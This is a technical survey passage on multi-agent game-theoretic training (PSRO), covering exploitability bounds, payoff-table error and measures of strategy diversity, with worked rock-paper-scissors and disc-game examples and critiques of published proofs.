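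*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) examined match results between seven versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and several older programs. The AlphaGo versions showed no cycle among themselves, but adding Zen, an older commercial program, produced one. An AlphaGo version that relied on its value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a version that relied on its policy network, which suggests moves. The policy version beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version. The complete AlphaGo beat all three, so the cycle lay below the top of the ranking.

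The same limit affects training, because many versions of PSRO use only the payoff table to choose the next mixture to train against. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any rule that does this, any starting strategy and any number N, there is a symmetric game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. This holds even when the oracle returns exact best responses. However, each game is built to defeat one particular rule, so the theorem does not predict how long training takes in ordinary games.

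A common remedy is to test against a larger pool of opponents. Because true best responses take too much computation, *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) measures how much a player could gain by switching to any strategy from training or from a fixed additional set. A larger pool can reveal more weaknesses, but the result is still a lower bound on exploitability.

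This bound can even rank methods in the wrong order. Wang, Ma and Wellman tested it on Leduc poker, a six-card game for which a computer can find exact best responses. They ran three training methods three times each and pooled the resulting 1,350 strategies per player. Fictitious play's mixtures were less exploitable than those of the other two methods when measured against this pool, but more exploitable when measured against exact best responses. Despite its size, the pool contained few good opponents for fictitious play. Wang, Ma and Wellman suggest that training against an even mixture of past strategies makes fictitious play's own strategies harder for the rest of the pool to exploit.

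### What low exploitability guarantees

If a program has exploitability e in the whole game, then by definition no opponent can win more than e per game on average against it, provided they play both seats equally often. This guarantee holds even if the opponent is unlike any the program faced in training, knows the program's full strategy, and changes its own play from game to game.

The guarantee holds only if the game is two-player and zero-sum, and the program keeps to its strategy and makes fresh random choices in each game that the opponent cannot foresee. The bound applies to the average result, so a lucky opponent can win more over a short match. For example, someone who plays the safest mixture of rock and paper should expect to lose at most 33 more rounds than they win in every 100, but can do worse in a particular set of 100.

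The average over seats can also hide a difference between them. A program that plays one seat perfectly can fall short of the value of the game by as much as 2e in the other.

### A conditional bound for outside opponents

Robustness inside the population is evidence of robustness against outside opponents only under an additional assumption. One such assumption is that outsiders are not much better at beating the population's members than some mixture of those members is.

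Let x be the meta-game equilibrium of a symmetric game. Suppose that for every outside strategy z there is a mixture h in the hull such that

u(z, i) ≤ u(h, i) + d  for every member i.

Each z may have a different h, but the same d must work for all of them. The bound then takes two steps:

1. Average the inequality over the members, using the probabilities with which x plays them. This gives u(z, x) ≤ u(h, x) + d.
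2. Because x is an equilibrium of the meta-game, no mixture in the hull wins anything against it, so u(h, x) ≤ 0.

Together they give u(z, x) ≤ d, so the equilibrium loses at most d per game to any opponent. In an asymmetric game, the same argument applies to each seat, and the average loss over the two seats is again at most d.

If the population is rock and paper, the outsider is scissors. Scissors earns 1 against paper, while no mixture of rock and paper earns more than 0 against paper, so d must be at least 1. Choosing paper as h shows that d = 1 is enough. The bound therefore allows a loss of 1, which is what always-paper loses to scissors.

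The bound is more useful when the opponent's play is limited. Suppose an opponent plays scissors at most 10% of the time and otherwise plays rock or paper. Let h be the same strategy with every scissors replaced by paper. Scissors never earns more than 1 above what paper earns against the same member, so d = 0.1, and always-paper loses at most 0.1 per game. This guarantee covers only opponents who stay within the 10% limit, and it fails if an opponent notices that the program always plays paper and starts playing scissors more often.

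A large d does not prove that the equilibrium is weak. Suppose a population consists of rock, paper and scissors, and its equilibrium plays each a third of the time. A new strategy wins 3 against rock but loses 2 to paper and 2 to scissors. No mixture of the three moves earns more than 1 against rock, so d must be at least 2. Yet the new strategy loses an average of ⅓ per game to the equilibrium, which doesn't play rock often enough for the wins against it to offset the losses to paper and scissors.

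Developers seldom know d, because the condition covers every strategy outside the population. Finding it requires searching the whole game for the strategy that most outperforms the hull. A developer who can do this search can usually also compute a best response to the equilibrium, which gives the equilibrium's exploitability directly. Training more opponents can't replace the search, because each opponent gives only a lower bound on d.

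The difficulty remains in recent work such as *Virtual Double Oracle*, in which Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki propose giving each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been available from the start of training. They prove a bound on within-population exploitability that shrinks with the number of learning rounds, provided that adding strategies does not disturb the mixture too much. The bound does not cover the additional exploitability from strategies that training has not discovered. Measuring that requires an exact best response in the full game.

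### Errors in the table itself

The argument so far assumes that the payoff table is exact, but its entries are usually averages over a limited number of games. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* includes a lemma showing that if no entry is wrong by more than ε, then at an equilibrium of the estimated table neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching to another member of the population.

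In a zero-sum game, averaging over the two seats improves this bound to ε. In the symmetric case, for example, any member's estimated payoff against the equilibrium is at most 0, and its true payoff exceeds the estimate by at most ε, so its true payoff is at most ε.

Small samples make this guarantee weak. The 2018 analysis of three AlphaGo versions, with 63, 65 and 133 games between the pairs, could bound the error at ε = 0.15 with only 78% confidence. At that confidence, the lemma guarantees that neither of the other two versions wins more than 65% of its games against the version at equilibrium.

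Lowering ε to 0.02 with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 games per pairing for three programs, according to the same calculation, which uses Hoeffding's inequality. For 100 programs it takes about 15,000 games for each of the 4,950 pairings, or about 75 million in total. These are worst-case figures, and if one program wins by a wide margin, far fewer games are enough to establish that it is stronger.

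With an inexact table, the conditional bound becomes d + ε, where ε comes from error inside the meta-game. Playing more games brings ε towards 0 but never changes d, so a precise table for rock and paper still contains no information about scissors.

### Properties of population exploitability

The exploitability of the meta-game equilibrium is an unreliable measure of progress, because it can rise when the population improves or stays equally good. In the game with strategies A, B and C, a population that contains only A has exploitability 2. Adding B moves the equilibrium to B, which has exploitability 5, although the developer could still play A.

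Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, therefore measure the population by its safest mixture. They prove two properties of population exploitability for two-player zero-sum games:

- **It never rises as the hull grows.** A larger hull still contains every mixture of the smaller one, so the minimum over it cannot be higher.
- **It is zero exactly when the hull contains an equilibrium of the whole game.** Only an equilibrium has zero exploitability, so the minimum is zero exactly when the hull contains one.

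In rock-paper-scissors, population exploitability is 1 with rock alone, ⅓ with rock and paper, and 0 with all three. In the other game, adding B leaves it at 2, and adding C lowers it to 0. The hull can grow without reducing exploitability, so whether greater diversity helps depends on which strategies it adds.

Wang, Ma and Wellman recommend the same measure under an older name, the regret of the minimum-regret constrained profile, with regret summed over players. One of their examples shows how other measures can mislead. Fictitious play and double oracle produce the same two strategies, but exploitability is 1.5 for fictitious play and 2 for double oracle because they weight the strategies differently. In the next round, fictitious play adds no new strategy, but its exploitability falls to 1.37 because it shifts weight between the two. The population exploitability is 1.22 throughout.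 Comparisons of training methods should therefore use the same rule to choose a mixture from each population.

A population exploitability of zero guarantees that a safe mixture exists, but the developer still has to find it. Suppose that strategy D draws with everything and that F beats E. A population of D and E has a population exploitability of zero because D never loses. D and E always draw with each other, so every mixture of them is an equilibrium of the meta-game, including always playing E, which loses every game to F. Yao and colleagues state that when population exploitability is zero, a meta-game equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the whole game. This is true of at least one meta-game equilibrium, but not necessarily of the one a solver returns.

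To compute population exploitability exactly, a developer can solve a game in which one side must use the population and the other may use any strategy. For a population of rock and paper, the table has two rows and three columns, and the restricted side loses ⅓ per game under best play. In a two-player zero-sum game, a linear program can find the safest mixture. Wang, Ma and Wellman describe this search as a non-convex problem, which is hard to solve reliably, but that description applies to games in general. The difficulty in the zero-sum case is the size of the table, which needs a column for every pure strategy in the game.

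In larger games, trained opponents must replace the missing columns. Zhang and colleagues use neural networks to estimate population exploitability this way, then use the estimates to choose which candidate strategy to add. If the trained opponents fail to exploit a weakness, the estimate is too low.

*Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) found that training against the safest mixture did not necessarily produce better populations. That mixture may hardly change when a new strategy joins, so the oracle keeps returning similar responses. A developer may therefore want to train against one mixture and play another.

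### Safety without large wins

As rock-paper-scissors showed, an equilibrium strategy may win nothing from a weak opponent. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) measured how much a near-equilibrium strategy fails to win from such an opponent in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. One player used a strategy from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium by repeatedly correcting its past mistakes. After 1,000 iterations, the strategy's exploitability in Leduc poker was about 0.00001. Its opponent was a neural network trained for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method. In both games, the network was slightly more exploitable than a player who chooses moves at random.

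| Game | CFR+ won per game | A best response would win | Share won by CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 0.72 | 2.39 | 30% |
| Liar's Dice | 0.655 | 0.79 | 83% |

Timbers and colleagues give the share for Liar's Dice as 87%, but their payoffs yield 83%. The winnings are averages over 1,024 games, so luck has some effect. When CFR+ played itself in Leduc poker for the same number of games, one side won an average of 0.094 per game because of both luck and the advantage of one seat. Even with an error of that size, CFR+ would still win far less than a best response does.

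An equilibrium strategy profits only from moves that lose against the equilibrium itself. Poker has many of these, such as folding a very strong hand. Other mistakes, such as bluffing too often, may lose nothing unless the opponent changes strategy to punish them.

For the same reason, a narrow loss to an equilibrium player is poor evidence of robustness. The A2C network lost only 0.72 per game to a nearly perfect poker strategy, but a best response to the network would have won more than three times as much.

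Populations with equal safety can also differ in how well they exploit mistakes. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the disc game, in which payoffs grow with distance from the centre. Three evenly spaced points form a triangle whose convex hull contains the centre, whether they are near the centre or further out, so either population has zero population exploitability. Against an opponent who always plays one point halfway to the edge, the best reply from a triangle with points also halfway out earns 0.22, compared with 0.43 from a triangle with points at the edge. Balduzzi and colleagues add that if a game had a move that always forced a tie, finding an equilibrium would be trivial, but all the other strategies and counter-strategies would remain to be learned.

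To win more, a program has to depart from the equilibrium and rely on a prediction of how the opponent will play. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on poker programs that adapt to their opponents, notes that a best response can itself be highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong.

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) works out this trade-off for matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. At equilibrium, both choose at random and win nothing on average. Suppose the first player believes that the second always shows heads, acts on this belief with probability λ, and otherwise chooses at random. If the belief is right, the first player wins λ on average, which is 1 − λ less than the maximum of 1. If the second player in fact always shows tails, the first loses λ on average, which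 is 1 + λ less than the maximum. Any strategy that falls short by at most 1 − λ when the belief is right can fall short by at least 1 + λ when it is wrong.

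## Measures of population diversity

Population exploitability cannot rise when the policy hull grows, so developers have a reason to add strategies that differ from those they already have. An oracle trained only to score well against the current mixture may return near-copies of existing strategies. Researchers have therefore proposed numerical measures of diversity that the oracle can increase along with its score.

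Some measures count two strategies as different when they get different results against the same opponents, and others when they take different actions. Bighashdel and colleagues list six measures, published between 2019 and 2023, and Zhang and colleagues still cited the source papers for all six in 2026.

### Measures based on results

A payoff-based measure represents each strategy by its row of the payoff table. The gamescape of a population is the set of all mixtures of these rows. In rock-paper-scissors the rows are (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0), so the gamescape is a triangle. In a transitive game any two rows differ only by a constant, so the gamescape is a line segment.

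**Effective diversity**, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, measures how strongly the members of the meta-game equilibrium beat one another:

d = Σ pᵢ · pⱼ · max(u(i, j), 0)

The sum runs over all pairs of members, and p is the equilibrium mixture. Members with zero probability at equilibrium add nothing to the sum. In rock-paper-scissors, each of the three winning pairings has probability 1/9 and a payoff of 1, so the effective diversity is ⅓.

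If the meta-game has several equilibria, Balduzzi and colleagues use the one with maximum entropy, and this choice can change the effective diversity. For example, if a fourth move that ties with everything is added to rock-paper-scissors, the maximum-entropy equilibrium plays all four moves equally often and has an effective diversity of 3/16. Always playing the new move is also an equilibrium, but its effective diversity is 0.

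**Expected cardinality** comes from Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*. It uses a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random subsets that favours dissimilar items. The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply the payoff table M by its transpose to get the kernel matrix L = MMᵀ. Each entry of L measures how similar two rows are.
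2. Give each subset of members a probability proportional to the determinant of its part of L. This determinant is the squared volume of the box that the members' rows span, so two identical rows give 0.
3. Compute the average size of the subset drawn.

For rock-paper-scissors, L has 2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. The determinant is 1 for the empty subset, 2 for each single move and 3 for each pair. It is 0 for all three moves because their rows add up to zero. The determinants sum to 1 + 6 + 9 = 16, so the average subset size is (6 × 1 + 9 × 2)/16 = 1.5.

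There is a shortcut that avoids listing the subsets. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of L, which measure how far the rows extend in independent directions, then

expected cardinality = Σ λᵢ/(1 + λᵢ)

The eigenvalues here are 3, 3 and 0, which gives ¾ + ¾ + 0 = 1.5. No direction can contribute more than 1, so adding a new direction usually increases the sum more than extending a long one.

Perez Nieves and colleagues contrast expected cardinality with the rank of the payoff table, which is the number of independent directions regardless of their lengths. Suppose a population has one player, who chooses rock 99% of the time and scissors 1%, and a second player is added who chooses them 98% and 2% of the time. The rank rises from 0 to 2, but expected cardinality rises only from 0 to 0.0002.

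The value also depends on the units of payoff. If rock-paper-scissors is scored as the probability of winning minus one half, expected cardinality falls from 1.5 to 0.86 and effective diversity halves, although the game is the same.

**Distance to the convex hull of payoff rows** scores a new strategy rather than a whole population. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the squared distance from the new strategy's row to the nearest point of the gamescape. For a population of rock and paper, the rows are (0, −1) and (1, 0), and scissors has the row (−1, 1). The nearest point to scissors is the even mixture of rock and paper, (½, −½), so the squared distance is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5.

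Finding the nearest point takes a separate optimisation for every candidate, so Liu, Jia and colleagues train with a lower bound that has an explicit formula. For scissors the bound is also 4.5, but it can be 0 for new strategies that lie outside the gamescape. When the game is symmetric and zero-sum and the population has an odd number of members, the bound is 0 for every row that is a weighted sum of the existing rows, even if the weights are not probabilities. In the disc game, suppose the population is three evenly spaced points halfway from the centre to the edge. A new point at the edge, directly beyond one of them, has twice that member's payoffs. Its squared distance from the gamescape is 0.09, but the bound is 0.

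### Measures based on behaviour

**Occupancy mismatch**, the second measure from Liu, Jia and colleagues, compares how often policies reach each situation and what they do there. The occupancy of a policy π is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(situation s at step t) · π(a | s)

where a is an action and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The measure is the divergence between the occupancy of the new policy and that of the current equilibrium mixture, with both facing the same opponents. Any f-divergence will do, a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions.

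In a game with a single move, occupancy is the probability of each action. Total variation, an f-divergence, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities. In a population of rock and paper, the equilibrium always plays paper. Scissors therefore scores 1, the maximum, but so does rock, which is already in the population. Yao and colleagues point out that this happens because the measure compares the new policy with the equilibrium mixture, not with the whole population.

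In larger games, Liu, Jia and colleagues approximate the mismatch with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights. They train the second to reproduce the first's outputs on situations and actions from games played by the equilibrium mixture. The second network's error tends to be larger on unfamiliar ones, so it can serve as a reward for novelty.

**Distance to the policy hull**, which Yao and colleagues call policy space diversity, compares a new policy with every mixture of existing ones. This comparison needs care in games with several moves, because averaging the policies' action probabilities in each situation can misrepresent a mixture. For example, if policy A always goes left, policy B always goes right, and each makes two moves, a player who tosses a coin once to choose between them never goes left and then right. Averaging would produce that sequence a quarter of the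 time.

Yao and colleagues avoid this error with the sequence form, which records for each action the product of the player's own probabilities along the path to it. Averaging these products gives exactly the coin-toss mixture. The distance between policies π and π′ is then

dist(π, π′) = average of KL(π(s) ‖ π′(s)) over situations s

where π plays against a chosen opponent to generate the situations. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ π(a|s) · log(π(a|s)/π′(a|s)), summed over actions. The score of a new policy is its distance to the nearest policy in the hull.

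If π sometimes takes an action that π′ never takes, the divergence is infinite. The distance from rock and paper to scissors is therefore infinite when each policy always plays its own move. Neural networks usually give every action some probability, which keeps the distance finite. If each policy plays its own move 90% of the time and each other move 5%, the mixture of rock and paper nearest to scissors is the even one, at a distance of 2.38.

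The theory requires an opponent who gives every action some probability, so that no situation is left out. In their experiments, Yao and colleagues used the opponents' equilibrium mixture, which may reach some situations so rarely that differences there hardly affect the score. They also searched for the nearest policy in the hull by sampling, which tends to overestimate the distance and can give a bonus to a policy already inside the hull.

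### The unified diversity measure

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Diversity Measure for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a general formula based on eigenvalues. A developer chooses a list of numbers to describe each strategy, such as its payoff row or its action probabilities, and a kernel function that turns two such lists into a similarity score. The scores form a kernel matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ, and the diversity of the population is

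Σ f(λᵢ)

for some increasing function f. With payoff rows, ordinary products as the kernel and f(x) = x/(1 + x), this is expected cardinality. With f(x) = ln x, maximising it is equivalent to maximising the determinant of the matrix, another existing measure. The determinant for rock-paper-scissors is 0, even though no two of the moves are alike.

Liu, Yu and colleagues favour bounded functions such as f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) − ½, which gives rock-paper-scissors a diversity score of 0.91. Like expected cardinality, these functions limit how much any one direction can contribute to the score.

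They also present effective diversity as a special case, with f(x) = x and each payoff u(i, j) multiplied by pᵢpⱼ. But effective diversity is the sum of the sizes of these weighted payoffs, while the eigenvalues add up to the sum of their squares. For rock-paper-scissors, the sum of squares is 2/27, while effective diversity is ⅓. The two can also rank populations differently. In the five-move version of the game, where each move beats two others and loses to two, effective diversity rises to 0.4 but the sum of squares falls from 0.074 to 0.032. They do not list occupancy mismatch or the two distances to a hull as special cases.

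### Four tests on rock-paper-scissors

A simple way to compare the measures is to start with rock, paper and scissors and add one strategy:

1. **Copy**: a second scissors.
2. **Resign**: a move that loses 1 to each of the other three.
3. **Lookalike**: a new move with the same results as scissors against the present members.
4. **Dominant**: a move that wins 1 against each of the other three.

| Measure | Before | Copy | Resign | Lookalike | Dominant |
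|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective diversity | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Expected cardinality | 1.5 | 1.67 | 3 | 1.67 | 3 |
| Unified measure, bounded f | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.81 | 0.99 | 1.81 |
| Squared distance to payoff rows | – | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Occupancy mismatch | – | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance to policy hull | – | 0 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.74 |

The first three rows measure the population after the addition, and the last three measure only the new strategy. Total variation measures occupancy mismatch. The last row is for policies that play their own move 90% of the time and split the rest equally among the other moves.

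Adding a copy of a population member leaves effective diversity unchanged, because the original and the copy split the equilibrium probability that the original had alone. Expected cardinality rises to ⅚ + ⅚ ≈ 1.67, because the copy makes the kernel matrix larger and changes its eigenvalues from 3, 3, 0 to 5, 5, 0, 0. The gamescape is still a triangle, but its corners now have four coordinates instead of three.

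Perez Nieves and colleagues use the unscaled payoff table in their definition, pseudocode and worked example, but two of their proofs assume that every row has length 1. Scaling the rows to length 1 does not stop expected cardinality from rising when the copy is added. In *Supplementary Material for A Unified Diversity Measure for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the eigenvalues of the scaled version are 3/2, 3/2 and 0 before the copy and 7/3, 5/3, 0 and 0 after it, so expected cardinality rises from 1.2 to 1.325.

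The same calculation refutes a claim by Perez Nieves and colleagues that the scaled value cannot exceed half the rank of the table. The rank here is 2, so the limit would be 1. The correct limit for n members and rank r is nr/(n + r), which is exactly 1.2 for rock-paper-scissors.

Occupancy mismatch also rewards the copy, because the copy always chooses scissors while the equilibrium plays each move a third of the time. Both distances to a hull are correctly 0.

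Adding a strategy that always resigns doubles expected cardinality. The strategy also scores highly on every other measure except effective diversity, which Balduzzi and colleagues designed to exclude such strategies, and resigning has zero probability at equilibrium. Expected cardinality does not distinguish good results from bad ones. Reversing all of one member's results leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so adding the dominant move gives the same expected cardinality as adding the resigning move.

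Expected cardinality does limit the reward for losing in the same way twice. Adding a first resigning move raises it by 1.5, but adding a second, which ties with the first, raises it by only 0.21. The sum of squared payoffs, a simpler measure, would rise by 6 each time. Perez Nieves and colleagues tested a random game with 150 strategies, 25 of them especially bad, and found that training with the square root of that sum as the bonus kept adding bad strategies. They argue that expected cardinality would select at most one of these, because the others would no longer be diverse.

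**Different behaviour with identical payoffs.** No payoff-based measure can distinguish the lookalike from a copy, because the two have the same payoff row. The lookalike may still be valuable, for example if it beats a move that has not yet appeared in training. Both behaviour-based measures give it a high score. Bighashdel and colleagues classify occupancy mismatch as a way to enlarge the gamescape, but the lookalike has the maximum mismatch and leaves the gamescape unchanged.

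Behaviour-based measures have the opposite weakness, because they can reward differences that do not affect outcomes. If the lookalike were scissors made with the left hand, these measures would still reward it, even though it would have the same results as ordinary scissors against every possible opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues exclude such differences, but the payoff table alone is not enough to distinguish a useful lookalike from left-handed scissors.

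**A dominant member.** When a dominant move is added to rock, paper and scissors, effective diversity drops to 0 because the equilibrium then consists of that move alone. This is reasonable as a description of the best current play but misleading as a description of the population, which still contains the other three moves. The other measures give the dominant move a high score, but for most of them the score doesn't reflect its strength, because resigning scores just as well.

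### Diversity as a training bonus

Most of these measures enter training as an extra term in the oracle's objective. Instead of only maximising its payoff against the opponents' mixture σ, the new strategy x maximises

u(x, σ) + τ · diversity

where τ sets the weight of the bonus. For expected cardinality and the unified measure, the diversity term is the value of the population with x added. For the others, it is the score of x itself.

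A large enough weight τ on the diversity bonus can make the oracle return a bad strategy. Suppose the population contains rock, paper and scissors, σ plays each a third of the time, and the only other move is resigning. Another copy of scissors earns 0 against σ and would bring the population's expected cardinality to 5/3, while resigning earns −1 and would bring it to 3. The oracle therefore prefers resigning once τ exceeds ¾, or once it exceeds ⅓ if the bonus is instead the squared distance to the payoff rows.

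In one experiment, Perez Nieves and colleagues raised the weight on diversity from almost 0 to nearly 0.7 over 50 rounds and gave the rest of the weight to payoff. By the end, diversity counted about 2.3 times as much as payoff, which is enough to favour resigning in the small example. For games given as complete payoff tables, they instead had the oracle choose, with probability 0.15, the pure strategy that added most to diversity, whatever its payoff. Otherwise it chose an ordinary best response.

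They state that the best response with their bonus is unique because expected cardinality is strictly concave. They prove that it is concave in the kernel matrix, but this does not imply that it is concave in the strategy. If the population contains only the uniform strategy and the opponent also plays it, every reply earns 0 and adds 0 to expected cardinality, so every reply is a best response.

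They also state that each strategy trained with the bonus enlarges the gamescape. This is not always true, because once the population contains rock, paper and scissors, every strategy in the game has a row inside the triangle. Yao and colleagues prove that population exploitability need not fall even when the gamescape grows.

Liu, Jia and colleagues use two bonuses, each with its own weight, and train in two stages. In the first, the new policy learns from the game's reward plus the novelty reward for unfamiliar situations and actions. In the second, they measure the policy's payoff row and calculate which changes to the row would increase its distance from the gamescape. They then pick opponents for which a change would affect that distance most, and train the policy to do better or worse against each, depending on the direction of the change. This second bonus can therefore teach a policy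 to lose to particular opponents. They place this stage last because starting it with a poor policy can lead to lower rewards. Yao and colleagues suspect that the late start guards against deliberate losing.

To encourage distance from the policy hull, Yao and colleagues add a reward based on the policy's divergence from the nearest sampled mixture. The policy can then learn from ordinary game experience without a payoff row. A large enough weight on this reward would still favour resigning, because resigning is far from every existing policy.

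### Rectified Nash response

Balduzzi and colleagues also bring effective diversity into training through a method they call rectified Nash response. In ordinary PSRO with a Nash equilibrium, a new strategy trains against the whole equilibrium mixture. In the rectified version, every member with positive equilibrium probability produces a successor, which trains only against the equilibrium members that its parent beats or ties with, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. Rock's successor, for example, trains against rock and scissors but not paper.

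The disc game shows why Balduzzi and colleagues have agents ignore their weaknesses in training. Among the points A = (0.5, 0), B = (−0.25, 0.43) and C = (−0.25, −0.43), A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The payoff of a point x against B is 0.43x₁ + 0.25x₂, so training A against B moves it in the direction (0.43, 0.25). A step of 0.2 times this vector takes A to (0.59, 0.05), further from the centre. Training A against C, which beats it, moves it in the direction (−0.43, 0.25), and a step of the same size takes it to (0.41, 0.05), closer to the centre.

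If all three strategies train against the opponents they beat, the triangle grows and they become better at exploiting one another. If they train against the opponents they lose to, the triangle shrinks and they become more alike. Rock, for example, would learn to resist paper by becoming more like scissors. Training against the full equilibrium mixture changes nothing, because every strategy earns 0 against it.

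AlphaStar's league training did the reverse and gave most weight to opponents that a learner still lost to. The league's main agents each had to be strong against every opponent, whereas Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a population that covered as many effective ways of playing as possible.

Ignoring weaknesses can make the method fail. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that it can produce a large population of specialists if every member has a weakness that no other member shares. Perez Nieves and colleagues describe another failure, using a game from earlier work that adds a move X to rock-paper-scissors. X wins 0.4 against each of the other three moves. Once the population contains rock, paper and scissors, rock's successor trains against rock and scissors with equal weight. Rock earns 0 against rock and 1 against scissors, a total of 1, while X earns only 0.8, so the successor is another rock.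 The same happens with paper and scissors, so the method never finds X. Ordinary PSRO finds it immediately, because X earns 0.4 against the full mixture and the other moves earn 0.

This failure depends on the version of the method. Balduzzi and colleagues' written description fixes the opponents according to the parent's results, as above. Their pseudocode instead keeps all the equilibrium opponents and replaces the successor's own losses with zeros. X then scores 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2 and rock scores 1, so the method finds X.

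## Whether more diversity means less exploitability

The usual case for a diversity bonus rests on the gamescape, the set of all mixtures of a population's payoff rows. It has three premises:

1. Training with the bonus enlarges the gamescape.
2. A larger gamescape means a stronger population.
3. A stronger population is harder to exploit.

Perez Nieves and colleagues state the first premise as a proposition about expected cardinality. The proposition can fail once the gamescape contains the row of every strategy in the game, as the previous section showed.

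The second premise comes from Balduzzi and colleagues, who measure a population's performance by its result at the equilibrium of the meta-game against another population. If the opponents stay the same, this result cannot get worse when the gamescape grows. Each point g of the gamescape lists the average payoffs of one mixture against each opponent, and the performance is

v = max over g of min over j of gⱼ

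A larger gamescape contains all the old points, so the maximum cannot fall. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore aim to grow the gamescape instead of finding the best agent.

The argument is invalid because it uses "stronger" in two senses. In the second premise it means stronger against the opponents in the payoff table, but the third premise is true only if it means stronger against every opponent in the game. If the table had a column for every strategy in the game, the two senses would be the same and the argument would be valid. Balduzzi and colleagues define such a complete gamescape but note that nobody can compute it when there are infinitely many agents.

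### A larger gamescape can be easier to exploit

Suppose the opponent population in rock-paper-scissors contains only rock. Each payoff row is then a single number, the average result against rock. A row population containing only the uniform mixture scores 0, so its gamescape is {0}. In a row population of rock and paper, rock scores 0 and paper scores 1, so the gamescape is the interval [0, 1].

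If the opponent can use any strategy in the game, the uniform mixture loses nothing on average, so the row side has exploitability 0. The safest mixture of rock and paper can lose ⅓ on average, so the population with the larger gamescape is more exploitable. This is still true when the other seat is included. The opponent population always loses 1 to paper, so population exploitability, averaged over the seats, is ½ with the uniform mixture and ⅔ with rock and paper.

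Yao and colleagues prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lowering population exploitability. Replacing rock and paper with the uniform mixture shrinks the gamescape and lowers exploitability, so enlargement isn't necessary. Reversing the replacement enlarges the gamescape but raises exploitability, so enlargement isn't sufficient either.

In training, developers add strategies rather than replace them, and an addition can never raise population exploitability. They therefore need to know which addition lowers it most. In the table, the row population starts as rock and paper, and rock is still the only opponent in the meta-game. "Resign" loses 1 to every other move.

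| Strategy added | Payoff against rock | Gamescape | Row-side exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | [0, 1] | ⅓ |
| Uniform mixture | 0 | [0, 1] | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | [−1, 1] | 0 |
| Resign | −1 | [−1, 1] | ⅓ |

Adding the uniform mixture makes the row side unexploitable without changing the gamescape. Adding scissors enlarges the gamescape as much as adding resigning does, but only scissors reduces exploitability.

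Yao and colleagues prove the theorem with a similar choice between two additions. One player in their game has stronger versions of the three moves, R′, P′ and S′, which also beat the ordinary move of the same type. This player already holds scissors, R′ and P′, and the opponent population consists of rock, paper and an even mixture of the two. Adding S′ leaves the gamescape unchanged, because S′ gets the same results as scissors against these opponents. Adding an even mixture of rock and R′ enlarges the gamescape. But against an unrestricted opponent, S′ raises the average win the player can guarantee from 1/5 to 1/3. The mixture of rock and R′ leaves it at 1/5, because R′ alone does at least as well against every move.

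They also give an example in a symmetric game where the population is A and B and the candidates are C, which lies inside the gamescape, and D, which wins 1 against both members. The row side contributes about 0.17 to population exploitability if C joins and 2 if D joins. But D is also the better response to the current population, so ordinary PSRO would choose it over C too. The example therefore shows a risk in selecting for payoff as much as in selecting for diversity.

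### Enlarging the policy hull instead

Yao and colleagues propose using distance from the policy hull as the bonus, in a method called PSD-PSRO. They prove that as long as population exploitability is above zero, an exact maximiser of payoff plus bonus lies outside the hull for at least one player. If no maximiser enlarges either hull, population exploitability is zero. The proof takes three steps:

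1. If population exploitability is above zero, the meta-game equilibrium is not an equilibrium of the whole game. At least one player therefore has a best response that earns more than anything in that player's hull.
2. Strategies inside the hull receive no bonus, so none of them scores more than the equilibrium payoff.
3. The best response scores more than that even without a bonus, so the maximiser must lie outside the hull.

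The theorem assumes that the oracle solves this problem exactly. In practice, reinforcement learning finds only an approximate solution.

The proof uses only the facts that the bonus is zero inside the hull and never negative. The squared distance to the payoff rows has both properties, so with exact optimisation the same guarantee holds for that bonus. It also holds for ordinary PSRO, which has no bonus. The theorem shows that a policy-hull bonus does not harm convergence in this sense, but gives no reason to expect the bonus to help.

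Enlarging the hull does not guarantee any reduction in population exploitability. Yao and colleagues add that it "hence" reduces exploitability, but their earlier result shows only that exploitability cannot rise. Suppose a game has 100 strictly ranked strategies, the higher-ranked one always wins 1, and the population starts with only the lowest. Every strategy ranked above the current population is a best response, so an exact oracle may return the next one up each time. The distance bonus does not break the tie, because all the missing strategies are equally far from the hull. Each addition makes the hull strictly larger, yet population exploitability stays at 1 until the top strategy joins as the 99th addition.

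*Simulation-Free PSRO* makes the broader claim that behaviour-based bonuses in general guarantee a larger hull and so lower population exploitability. Occupancy mismatch, one of the measures it cites, does not fit this claim because it can reward a copy of an existing strategy.

### What the bonuses achieved in experiments

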